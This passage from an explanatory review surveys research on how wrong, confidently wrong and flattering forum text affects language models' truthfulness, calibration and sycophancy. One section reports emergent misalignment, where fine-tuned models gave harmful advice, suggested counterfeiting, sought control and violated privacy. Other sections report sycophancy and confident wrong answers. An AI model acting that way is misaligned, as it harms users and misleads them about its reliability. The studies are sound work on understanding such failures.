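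A model can also do well on the new version without knowing the facts. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned a small model on half of the answer pairs without showing it the questions. It then picked the true answer in 83% of the remaining pairs. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, reached 68.9% using only six surface features of each answer, such as its length and the amount of hedging. The most useful feature was the number of negations, which makes sense because the questions are about misconceptions and the true answer is often some form of "no". They also released a cleaned set of 476 pairs in which the six features barely predict the true answer.

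None of this shows that GPT-5 relied on such shortcuts, but a score near 100% is weak evidence that a model has stopped repeating popular errors in general, especially because the questions have been public since 2021 and may be in newer models' training data.

A more important limitation for this question is that TruthfulQA tests finished models without controlling their training text, so it can't show how a given mixture of right and wrong answers affects a model.

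### Scattered mistakes and shared ones

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, controlled the exact mix of right and wrong answers. The main experiment trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems covering arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the corpus, the errors were random. In another, the wrong solutions to each type of problem all contained the same systematic error, so they followed a consistent rule.

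Krestnikov measures a model's preference as the share of probability that goes to the correct solution, out of the total for that solution and every wrong one that the error generator could have written:

$$\frac{c}{c+w_1+w_2+\dots+w_n},$$

where $c$ is the probability of the correct solution and $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the probabilities of the $n$ possible wrong ones.

Half the solutions to each problem are correct, so a model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text gives correct solutions a share of 50%. A higher share means the model favours correct solutions even though correct and incorrect ones appear equally often in the text.

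The usual test compares the correct solution with a single wrong one, which overstates the effect. Suppose an error can take 12 forms, about the average in this corpus, and the model hasn't learned which form goes with which problem. It might give the correct solution a probability of 50% and each wrong one about 4%. The correct solution is then twelve times as likely as each wrong one, even though the model is as likely to be wrong as right. Comparing the correct solution with all the wrong ones combined corrects for this, giving it a 50% share.

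The table shows the difference this makes. "Pairwise wins" is the percentage of problems on which the model scores the correct solution above the one wrong solution in the corpus. (This comparison averages the score per token.)

| Model size (parameters) | Random errors: pairwise wins | Random errors: share | One false rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
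| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

When the errors are random, the pairwise test suggests a strong preference for the correct solution at every model size. The share shows this preference only at 86 million parameters, where it is 9 points above chance and the pairwise result is 37 points above chance.

Small models assign some probability to solutions that never appeared in training, so their low shares don't mean that they prefer errors. When Krestnikov trained a 3.5-million-parameter model on a related corpus with no errors, its share was only 64.1%, compared with 99.7% for the 86-million-parameter model. On a second corpus, where each problem came with either correct or wrong solutions, models with at least 12 million parameters preferred the correct ones.

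With one false rule, no model preferred the correct solution. The shares are slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter on average, and models tend to assign higher probability to shorter strings. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%.

Another experiment shows how misleading the pairwise test can be. Krestnikov gave each type of problem two false rules instead of one and picked between them at random. In the smallest models, pairwise wins jumped from 47% to 79%, while the share stayed at about 48%. In an earlier version of the paper, Krestnikov used this jump as the main evidence that models favour truth because it is easier to compress. Krestnikov has withdrawn that argument and the claim that models reject more complicated false rules more easily.

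Larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, behaved similarly. The share was 54.5% to 56.8% against random errors and 49.3% to 50.7% against one false rule. Krestnikov also tried a learnable pattern of errors, in which the last digit of one number in the problem determined which error appeared. The share then fell to between 43% and 45%. The correct solution still beat the particular wrong one in the corpus, so it isn't clear whether the models had moved towards the false system or had only become less confident in the correct one.

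The one exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a solution, by a fixed amount, and left the remaining steps correct. With this rule, the 86-million-parameter model had a share of 55.6%. Consistency alone therefore doesn't always protect an error, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference.

### What this suggests about crowd answers

The falling-ball question can produce both sorts of mistake. Some people will slip in the arithmetic and get various wrong times. Others will forget the square root and so follow a consistent false rule, which gives 4 seconds for a 20-metre drop, 9 seconds for 45 metres and 16 seconds for 80 metres. The correct times are 2, 3 and 4 seconds. If Krestnikov's results carry over to web text, the arithmetic slips should mostly have little effect on what a model learns, but it could still learn the rule without the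 square root.

Scattered mistakes have a second disadvantage, which the share is designed to exclude. A chatbot usually gives one answer, so the user needs the correct answer to be the most likely one. It can be the most likely just because the mistakes are split among different wrong answers, even if the model has no preference for the truth. When Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models solve new problems, those trained with random errors got 52.8% right, and those trained with one false rule got 35.5%.

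The balance between right and wrong answers matters too. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct one still had a 36% share, well above its 20% frequency. The other 64% was spread over about eight possible errors per problem, averaging 8% each. But when 60% of the solutions followed one false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, rising to 90% when 80% followed it. If most people on a forum share a misconception, a model could therefore learn to prefer it to the correct answer.

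This is an inference from small models trained on synthetic mathematics, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. Real web text also contains much more evidence about which answer is right. Physics textbooks, for example, contain plenty of other evidence for including the square root, whereas Krestnikov's models were trained only on the contradictory solutions. But many misconceptions, such as the one about smashed mirrors, don't conflict with a calculation that a model could learn.

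Krestnikov also tested real prose, using Wikipedia paragraphs. Replacing names consistently throughout the corpus (every "France" became "Japan", every "Paris" became "Tokyo") produced models that did not favor the original paragraphs, which won 46% to 49% of comparisons. For random replacements, there were too many possible false paragraphs to calculate a fair share. A closer test for forums would collect questions on which people tend to make the same error and questions on which their errors differ, train matching models on each set of answers, and see which errors the models repeat.

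### How a model could represent truth

Besides learning which answer is most common, a model might learn to recognise signs that a text is reliable, and then give a rarer answer when the context calls for it. Researchers can often separate true statements from false ones using a language model's internal activations, even though nobody labelled its training text as true or false.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that models learn to distinguish true statements from false ones because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If a page claims that the moon landing was a hoax, it is more likely to claim later that the Earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can better predict the second, which lowers its loss.

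They worked out how much this helps in an artificial world where each training example contains two statements. With probability $\rho$ both are true, and otherwise both are random. When there are many possible false answers, knowing which case applies reduces the loss on the second answer by

$$H_2(\rho)=-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits. If half the examples are true, the saving is 1 bit. If 99% are true, it is only 0.08 bits.

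Even that small saving was enough in their experiments. A one-layer model trained on 99% true examples memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, and after around 7,500 it also began to represent whether the first statement was true. When "France" comes with "Paris", the signals from the two words partly cancel out, which doesn't happen with "Rome". The network then rescales every signal to a standard size, which magnifies what is left after a true statement. The model therefore predicts the next fact more confidently after a true statement than after a false one.

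In Llama-3-8B, a full-sized model, the correct final word of a factual sentence was 4.55 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. A simple classifier using the model's activations could separate true from false sentences with over 95% accuracy. Pushing the activations towards the "true" side made the correct word more likely, even after false sentences.

Their evidence that false statements cluster in real text is weaker. In a collection of news articles, two events from the same article both had the label "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But that label marks events that the article presents as not having happened, such as a cancelled meeting, and an article can correctly report several of those.

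In the artificial world, "true" means the answer that usually follows a given subject in the training text. A model that learned truth this way would treat a misconception as true if it were popular enough. Its internal signal would help it reject rare errors, but not the errors that most forum users share.

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose a related idea, the persona hypothesis, in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. They suggest that models group sources by shared features, such as a formal style. The BBC and the New York Times write in similar ways and agree on many facts, so a model could learn one representation for both. It could then use the wording of a question to infer which group the answer should come from.

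In their main experiment, they fine-tuned Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on some of TruthfulQA's questions and tested it on others. The questions are factually unrelated, so knowing that blood type doesn't affect personality doesn't help answer one about climate. Fine-tuning on true answers raised truthfulness on the new questions from 39% to 74%, and fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10%. Fine-tuning on ordinary question-and-answer sets of the same size didn't raise truthfulness. They could also use Alpaca's activations on the question alone to predict, somewhat better than chance, whether it would answer truthfully.

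The rise to 74% may overstate how much more truthful Alpaca became, because the model may partly have learned to deny things. Joshi and colleagues mention that "no" is often the right answer on TruthfulQA, and Namjoo and colleagues later showed how much negation reveals about which answer is correct. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, fine-tuning on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 31%, so in this test the harm from false answers carried over to new questions more clearly than the benefit from true ones.

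Joshi and colleagues then trained a small model on arithmetic from several invented sources, some reliable and some not. When the same sources were reliable on every operation, the model correctly treated a source as reliable or unreliable on an operation it hadn't seen that source use. When each source was right about a different set of operations, no clear pattern emerged. This matters for forums, where someone who writes well about cars may be wrong about medicine. A model can't group reliable text together if no visible feature of the text tracks reliability.

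Filtering might weaken these cues. A filter that mostly keeps tidy explanations leaves less contrast in style between careful and careless sources, and splitting threads into separate comments removes evidence of how reliable the rest of the discussion was. Developers could replace some of the lost information by labelling where each text came from. These are guesses based on the two theories, since neither group tested a web filter.

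### Truth and "sounding true" during pretraining

A model that can represent truth may not use that representation consistently. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested saved copies of Olmo 3 from different points in pretraining. They gave each copy obvious examples, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris, France", labelled true, and "The Renaissance began in Japan", labelled false. They then asked about common misconceptions and about claims that sound false but are true, such as "A day on Mercury lasts longer than its year".

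Accuracy didn't rise steadily with training. Some copies saved during training relied mostly on what was true, but later ones went back to relying on what sounded true before recovering. Similar swings appeared in other tests. In one, the answers to a series of sums happened to go 1, 2, 3, and the next answer broke the pattern. The 32-billion-parameter model got 81% of these problems right after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion, and about 82% after 2.21 trillion.

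Scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed steady throughout, so general instability doesn't explain the swings. A single further training step barely changed the results, and averaging five copies of the model reduced the swings but didn't remove them. Wen and colleagues suspect that shallow and general ways of solving a task compete for space in the model, and that the most recent training text affects which one the model uses. If so, the effect of a batch of forum answers could depend on its size and on when the model trains on it.

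The truth test is ambiguous, though, because what is true and what sounds true always agree in the obvious examples. A copy that goes by what sounds true may still represent the facts correctly but have inferred the wrong meaning for the labels. The swings may therefore reflect which pattern the model picks up from a prompt more than which facts it represents.

### Planted falsehoods and the decisions that depend on them

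*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) examines what happens after a model has learned a false answer. Tian and Rizoiu continued training eight existing models on text with planted errors, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Each false fact appeared in 1,000 statements. For comparison, they trained the same models on matching text with the true capitals.

The models preferred the planted capital to the real one in 95.8% to 100% of direct comparisons. Tian and Rizoiu then tested the models with a game that uses eight city cards. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and a fixed rule picks the card that best fits its answers. The rule picked the planted capital's card only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did after truthful training.

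Part of this gap comes from the game's design. Any two cards differ on four of the seven questions, and the planted card generally needs at least three of those four answers to beat the real one. But the false fact already had less effect on the individual answers, before the rule picked a card. On questions that separated the two capitals, the smallest model favoured the planted side 42% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% after truthful training. It seems to have learned the false sentence much more thoroughly than the fact the sentence describes.

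That isn't entirely reassuring, because the false training also caused other mistakes. Accuracy in the game fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points, with Google's Gemma-2-9B dropping from 88.1% to 61.7%. When a model's answers partly fit the real capital and partly fit the planted one, the rule can select a third city.

A correct direct answer didn't guarantee a correct decision either. In a run with 500 statements per fact, the smallest model still preferred the real capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly. But those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which its choice changed from the real capital to the planted one. In these cases, the false statements had nearly eliminated the model's preference for the real capital without reversing it. Tests like TruthfulQA check only the direct answer, so they could miss this damage.

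Tian and Rizoiu also trained a model on real Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts reported more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales. According to the police, 183 people had faced some form of legal action, and 24 of them had been charged over fires allegedly lit on purpose. After training on the posts, the model produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral text and 3 of 36 after corrected versions of the posts. The rate after the original posts ranged from 2 to 8 answers out of 12 across training runs. The model often repeated the arson story without the false number.

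The false passages made up 1.76% of the training tokens, a much larger share than a single rumour would normally have. The same share of Olmo 3's pretraining data would be about 100 billion tokens. The capitals experiment used a similarly high concentration of false statements, although these also had to override facts that the models already knew well. A falsehood about an obscure subject might need far fewer repetitions.

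### Fine-tuning on wrong advice

Fine-tuning on wrong answers can have much broader effects. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models fine-tuned on buggy code gave harmful responses to questions unrelated to code. Others have since produced this effect, called emergent misalignment, with incorrect medical advice. Fine-tuning on harmless versions of the same data doesn't have a comparable effect, so fine-tuning alone isn't the cause.

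*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same pattern for OpenAI's GPT-4o across several subjects. After fine-tuning on incorrect advice about car maintenance, the model suggested counterfeiting to someone who needed money quickly. Correct advice on the same subjects had no such effect. When the training data mixed correct and incorrect examples, the result depended on the proportion of incorrect ones. On average, subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, and they are also harder to filter out.

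The type of error in the training data also affects how a model misbehaves. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on wrong advice tend to recommend harmful things directly. Researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects. One explanation, similar to the persona hypothesis, is that the model learns to answer as a careless or malicious adviser instead of learning separate false facts.

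These experiments don't establish that wrong forum answers in pretraining have the same effect. Most or all of the examples in the harmful sets are bad, and they all push the model in the same direction. On the web, wrong answers are mixed with correct ones and with text on every other subject. Fine-tuning also comes late in training, so there is little later training that could undo its effects, whereas a base model still has to go through all of post-training. The effect can be easy to reverse. In GPT-4o, 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

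Fine-tuning also presents the wrong advice as an example of how the assistant itself should reply. In pretraining, the advice is something one person wrote on a forum, and the model can learn to predict such people without answering like them. A model that has already learned the correct advice may also learn from repeated bad advice what sort of assistant it should be. This explanation is plausible but hasn't been settled by experiment.

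The same fine-tuning can have different results. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned different checkpoints of Olmo 3 on insecure code, some became more misaligned and others slightly safer.

Fine-tuning data from forums and homework sites, like the ten million question-and-answer pairs that Yue and colleagues collected, is probably the closest everyday counterpart to the advice that misaligned GPT-4o. Its wrong answers also serve as examples for the assistant, but they are mostly ordinary mistakes in a largely correct set, whereas the advice was wrong on purpose.

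## Do confidently wrong answers make models overconfident?

Confidently wrong answers in the training text could raise the probability a model gives to false answers, or they could teach it to sound certain. These effects are distinct, because a chatbot may give an answer a probability of 55% and still state it without hedging. No published experiment seems to have tested either effect directly. But base models usually have well-calibrated probabilities, and much of the overconfidence researchers have measured appears only after post-training.

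### Measuring overconfidence

The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|,$$

where $n_m$ of the $N$ answers fall in bin $m$. Ten bins are typical, but three are enough for an invented example with 1,000 answers.

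| Answers in bin | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 55% | 50% | 5 points | 1.0 |
| 300 | 75% | 60% | 15 points | 4.5 |
| 500 | 95% | 75% | 20 points | 10.0 |

The calibration error is 15.5 points. The model is overconfident in every bin, but the formula ignores direction, so underconfidence would count the same. A model can also have a low error without being accurate. If it gives every option on a four-choice test 25%, its error is zero.

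The same formula works for confidence that a model expresses in words, once the words are converted to numbers. The simplest way to get a number is to ask the model for a percentage. *BAS* (2026) reports that errors are typically 60 to 90 points for confidence ratings on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be hard for OpenAI's models. Errors that large are possible only when a model gets most of the questions wrong while claiming to be fairly sure, so they partly reflect how hard the test is.

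### What a model learns from a 70% majority

There is a simple argument that pretraining calibrates a model to what people write. Suppose 70% of the people who answer a question online give answer A and the other 30% give answer B. If the model gives A a probability of $p$, its average loss on these answers is

$$-0.7\log p-0.3\log(1-p).$$

This is 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5, 0.61 when $p$ is 0.7, and 0.76 when $p$ is 0.9. The minimum is at exactly 0.7, so training pushes the model's confidence in A toward the share of writers who give that answer.

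Suppose 70% of writers agree on the answer to each of 100 questions, and the model assigns that answer a probability of 0.7. If the majority is right on 70 of the questions, the model is calibrated, even though most writers were wrong on the other 30. If the majority is right on only 50, the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Wrong answers don't necessarily make a model overconfident. They do when writers agree with one another more often than they are right, as they might about a popular misconception. The writers' tone makes no difference in this argument, since "It's definitely 4 seconds" and "maybe 4 seconds?" each count as one answer of 4 seconds.

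The argument depends on the model reproducing the frequencies in its training text. Krestnikov's models came close to doing so when the errors followed one false rule, but less close when the errors were random. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give a more general reason to expect models to do this. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but matches the text on only 60% of them. It could lower its loss by reducing its confidence on all of them, and they assume that pretraining finds improvements this easy. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind would help.

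"Calibrated" here means calibrated to the training text. To apply the result to a trivia test, Nakkiran and colleagues have to assume that similar questions make up a reasonable share of that text. The text's answers also have to be correct about as often as is assumed for the test, and popular errors would be a problem for this second condition.

The argument also assumes that every writer counts equally, but a filter can remove more answers from one side than the other. Suppose 100 answers are split 70 to 30, and a vote threshold removes 20 of the 30 minority answers. The majority then has 70 of the remaining 80, so the model's confidence rises from 70% to 87.5%. If majorities like this one are right only half the time, the model's overconfidence grows from 20 points to 37.5. If votes favour correct answers, the filter could help instead. Turning a thread into a flashcard with one marked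 answer removes the disagreement altogether.

Finally, the argument ignores everything else the model has read, such as textbooks that contradict the majority.

### Errors that need no wrong text

Language models would make things up even if everything on the web were accurate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show this by comparing producing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. Any base model can be used as a judge by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that the model's error rate when producing statements is at least about twice its error rate as a judge, minus terms that are small for a calibrated model when there are many possible false statements.

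Birthdays are the clearest example, because nothing about a stranger's name indicates which of 365 days is right. A model that has never seen the person's birthday can't tell whether a given date is correct, so it can't reliably produce the right one. Kalai and colleagues estimate how common these gaps are from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

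The estimate comes from Alan Turing's method for guessing how much a sample has missed. If you catch 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only one of their species in your net, about 20% of the butterflies still out there probably belong to species you haven't caught. In the same way, many facts seen only once suggest many facts never seen. The estimate doesn't assume that models forget what they have seen once.

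A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know". Pretraining doesn't teach it to do so reliably, because people who post a birthday usually give a date. Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training doesn't fix this, because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of grading, and the tenth gave only partial credit for admitting ignorance.

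"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model how confident it must be to answer, and penalising errors to match. For a threshold of $t$, a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. At a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would then expect to lose a point by answering ($0.8-0.2\times9=-1$), while one that is 95% sure would expect to gain half a point.

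This makes it harder to blame a chatbot's mistakes on wrong web pages, because a model can give a false birthday without having trained on a page that states it. Kalai and colleagues expect errors in the training text to make models worse, but they list this as one additional factor and don't estimate how large the effect is. They also note that post-training reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions.

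Missing facts and popular misconceptions should affect a base model's confidence differently, though. Asked for a birthday it doesn't know, a calibrated model spreads its probability over many dates, so its answer is almost certainly wrong but its confidence in that answer is tiny. It assigns a popular misconception a high probability. Misconceptions are therefore a better explanation than missing facts for overconfidence in a base model, even if missing facts cause more of its mistakes.

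### Base models are usually well calibrated

Base models mostly do well on calibration tests, which suggests that wrong web text doesn't make them badly overconfident in general. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that large models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's chart for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, shows good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it.

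Nakkiran and colleagues extended the test to open-ended answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. They used the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran over 650 such evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. When base models answered in a word or a sentence, nearly all were well calibrated, and small models were calibrated about as well as large ones.

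Base models became underconfident on mathematics when they wrote out their reasoning first. On school word problems, the most common final answer was almost always right, but many samples gave a different answer. The paper's theory predicts that calibration can fail here, because the model can't predict how likely it is to reach a given answer before it works through the problem.

These results are reassuring about ordinary questions, but they could hide overconfidence about misconceptions. Suppose 5% of a test's questions involve a popular error, and the model is overconfident by 40 percentage points on those. That would add at most about 2 points to the overall calibration error, which would be easy to miss. A better test would measure base models' calibration separately on questions that people tend to get wrong.

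### Post-training does more damage

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. They measured a model's confidence by the average probability it assigned to the tokens of its answer. Wrong answers with at least 95% confidence were 10 to 35 times as common after post-training. Mistral-Nemo-12B's calibration error rose from 1.7 to 26.4 points.

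High confidence also became a much weaker sign that an answer was right. Of the answers Mistral-7B gave with at least 95% confidence, about 4% were wrong before post-training and 25% after. Accuracy fell by roughly 8 to 11 points across the five models, which explains part of the rise in calibration error, but not a tenfold increase in confident mistakes.

The confident errors were most common for fairly obscure subjects, whose Wikipedia pages had between 10 and 10,000 views a month. Few people write about such subjects, so popular misconceptions are unlikely to be the main cause. It seems more likely that post-training turns the base model's uncertain guesses into confident ones.

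Rewarding correct answers could easily make a model overconfident. Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to answer A and 30% to answer B, and those probabilities are accurate. It is right 58% of the time ($0.7^2+0.3^2$) if it samples its answers in those proportions, but 70% of the time if it always answers A. A reward of one point for each right answer therefore pushes the model's probability for A towards 100%, even though A is right only 70% of the time. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) also attributes worse calibration after reinforcement learning to all-or-nothing rewards.

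It is less clear how much of the damage comes from fine-tuning on example replies, which uses the same loss as pretraining. In one model family, Nakkiran and colleagues found that the version with only this fine-tuning was better calibrated than the version then also trained on pairs of better and worse replies. But *BaseCal* (2026) cites evidence that both stages cause overconfidence.

### The chat format and the model's own answers

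Post-trained models usually run in a chat format, with special markers around the user's and the assistant's turns. Earlier comparisons often changed the training and the format together. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separated the two by testing six open models on MMLU, using the probabilities each model gave to the four options. The table shows the calibration error in percentage points.

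| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |
| Average | 6.2 | 19.3 | 22.0 |

Post-training added 13.1 points on average and the chat format added another 2.7, so the format makes the problem worse but doesn't account for most of it. Similarly, when Huang and colleagues gave three post-trained models the plain prompts they had used for the base models, highly confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models.

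Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether models trust an answer more when it seems to be their own. They showed each model a question and one of its four options, placed in either the assistant's turn or the user's, then asked how likely the option was to be right. Confidence averaged 15.8 points higher for answers in the assistant's turn when measured by the probability of the word "true", 18.1 points higher when the model gave a percentage, and 26.8 points higher when it chose from a scale from "very low" to "very high". OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with gaps of 8 to 22 points.

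The researchers call this "ownership bias", although most of the answers in the main experiment weren't really the model's own. They placed each of the four options in the assistant's turn, including those the model would never have chosen. The model's confidence in the four options should have added up to 100%, but the average totals ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on the method. When the options were in the user's turn, the totals still ranged from 135% to 243%. The bias therefore adds to a general tendency to overrate any answer the model is shown. Sycophancy would have the opposite effect, making the model more confident in the user's answers.

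The bias suggests a simple fix, which is to paste the model's answer into a user message before asking how confident it is. But none of these experiments varied the web text the models learned from, so they can't show whether cleaner text would have made the models less overconfident.

### Hedges and certainty in forum text

A base model's probabilities can be well calibrated even when its stated confidence is not. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, the calibration error averaged 39 points for the six base models and 61 for the post-trained models in the chat format. These figures are high partly because three of every four answers they rated were wrong. Still, the base models' error suggests that post-training isn't the only cause of overconfident wording, so it is reasonable to ask what models learn from the way people write.

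In the Stack Exchange part of The Pile, answers hedge more often than questions do. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, found that expressions of uncertainty such as "maybe it's" appeared 436 times per million words in answers and 222 times in questions. Expressions of certainty such as "I'm sure" appeared 104 times per million words in answers and 280 times in questions. The Pile kept only answers with at least three upvotes, so the hedged answers had also done reasonably well with voters.

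Confident and hedging words often don't show how sure the writer is. People asking questions wrote phrases like "I'm sure it's a simple error", which admits ignorance, and people answering used "I think" to correct someone politely. In a sample of 100 uses of "100%", 44 were negated, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and only three expressed complete certainty.

GPT-3 seems to have picked up some of these habits. It answered 42% of trivia questions correctly when the researchers began its answers with "I'm certain it's", and 56% when they began them with "I would need to double check but maybe it's". Across four sets of questions, accuracy averaged 47% with hedged openings and 40% with confident ones. A likely explanation is that GPT-3 associated confident phrases with people who were asking questions rather than answering them, although the researchers didn't test this by changing the training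 text.

But these phrases are rare. Even the hedges they counted appear only about once in every 2,300 words of answers. Many answers just state something, and readers take that as confidence. In a later study, *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people only the beginning of an AI's answer and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up themselves. People relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that began with something like "I'm certain". A model that copied the plainest forum answers would therefore sound confident without using words like "definitely".

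The same study suggests that human feedback makes this worse. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, base models hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while versions trained on human feedback did the reverse. A model trained to predict human ratings gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, confident phrases 0.82 and hedges −1.86. The human raters' own bias against hedges was small, with hedges appearing in 5.0% of the texts they rejected and 4.5% of those they chose. The raters also slightly preferred plain statements to emphatic ones.

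How confident a model sounds is a weak guide to whether its answer is right. When nine chatbots from 2023 expressed certainty, 47% of their answers were wrong, compared with 68% when they hedged. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) finds that Llama 3.1 8B's internal confidence mostly stays within a narrow range, whichever hedge it uses.

In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tried to trace models' stated confidence back to their training text. After a model had answered a question and rated its confidence, they retrieved ten training texts about the question's subject and ten that only resembled the request for a confidence rating. They estimated which texts had more influence on the rating by checking whether training on each text would push the model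 in a similar direction. The texts about the subject had more influence in only about 44% of comparisons for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, and in about 59% for the 7-billion-parameter version.

This fits the idea that some models learn to sound confident from text unrelated to the question. But the method estimates influence from the finished model, so it can't show how the model would have turned out without those texts. The two OLMo 2 models also gave opposite results.

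No published study seems to have varied the share of confidently wrong web text in pretraining and then measured calibration, so the claim that such text makes models overconfident has not been tested directly. Krestnikov varied the share of wrong solutions but measured which solution the models preferred, not calibration. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) measured calibration but varied how often facts appeared in synthetic biographies, not whether they were true.

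An experiment would need to vary the number of wrong answers and their tone separately. If the majority argument is right, changing "it's definitely 4 seconds" to "maybe 4 seconds" throughout the training text should change how the model words its answer but have little effect on the probability it gives to 4 seconds. Adding more of these wrong answers should raise that probability, even if they are worded tentatively.

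## Does forum text make models sycophantic?

Forum text probably isn't the main source of the flattery that people complain about in chatbots. On the same questions, people online are much blunter than chatbots, and models become far more flattering once developers fine-tune them on example replies. Base models do defer to claims in a prompt. They may have learned this partly from forums, but they could also have learned it from many other kinds of text.

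### Preference training or earlier data?

The usual explanation blames preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. If people prefer replies that agree with them, a model trained on their choices will learn to agree. The evidence comes partly from Sharma and colleagues, who studied human preference data from Anthropic in 2023. According to Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, they found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. People also sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic reply over a correct one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) adds a formal argument that training against a learned reward can amplify biases in the preference data. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

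OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o fits this explanation. In April 2025 the company released an update that users found fawning, then restored an earlier version a few days later. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI said it had overtrained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened other reward signals that had limited sycophancy.

The rival explanation is that models learn sycophancy earlier, during pretraining. In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found that large pretrained models already tended to agree with a user's stated opinion, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency. The most direct argument against forum text is their suggestion that such sycophancy is to be expected, because web text contains conversations between like-minded people on sites such as Reddit.

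Two attempts to check the result had conflicting results. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports that Google's larger PaLM base models were sycophantic, and that sycophancy increased with both model size and instruction tuning. But in 2023 the blogger nostalgebraist reran one of the Anthropic tests on OpenAI's models. The base models showed little or no sycophancy, and only some later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user. Base models from different companies may differ, but none of these companies had released its training data, so outsiders couldn't check whether the data explained the difference.

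### Three model families, stage by stage

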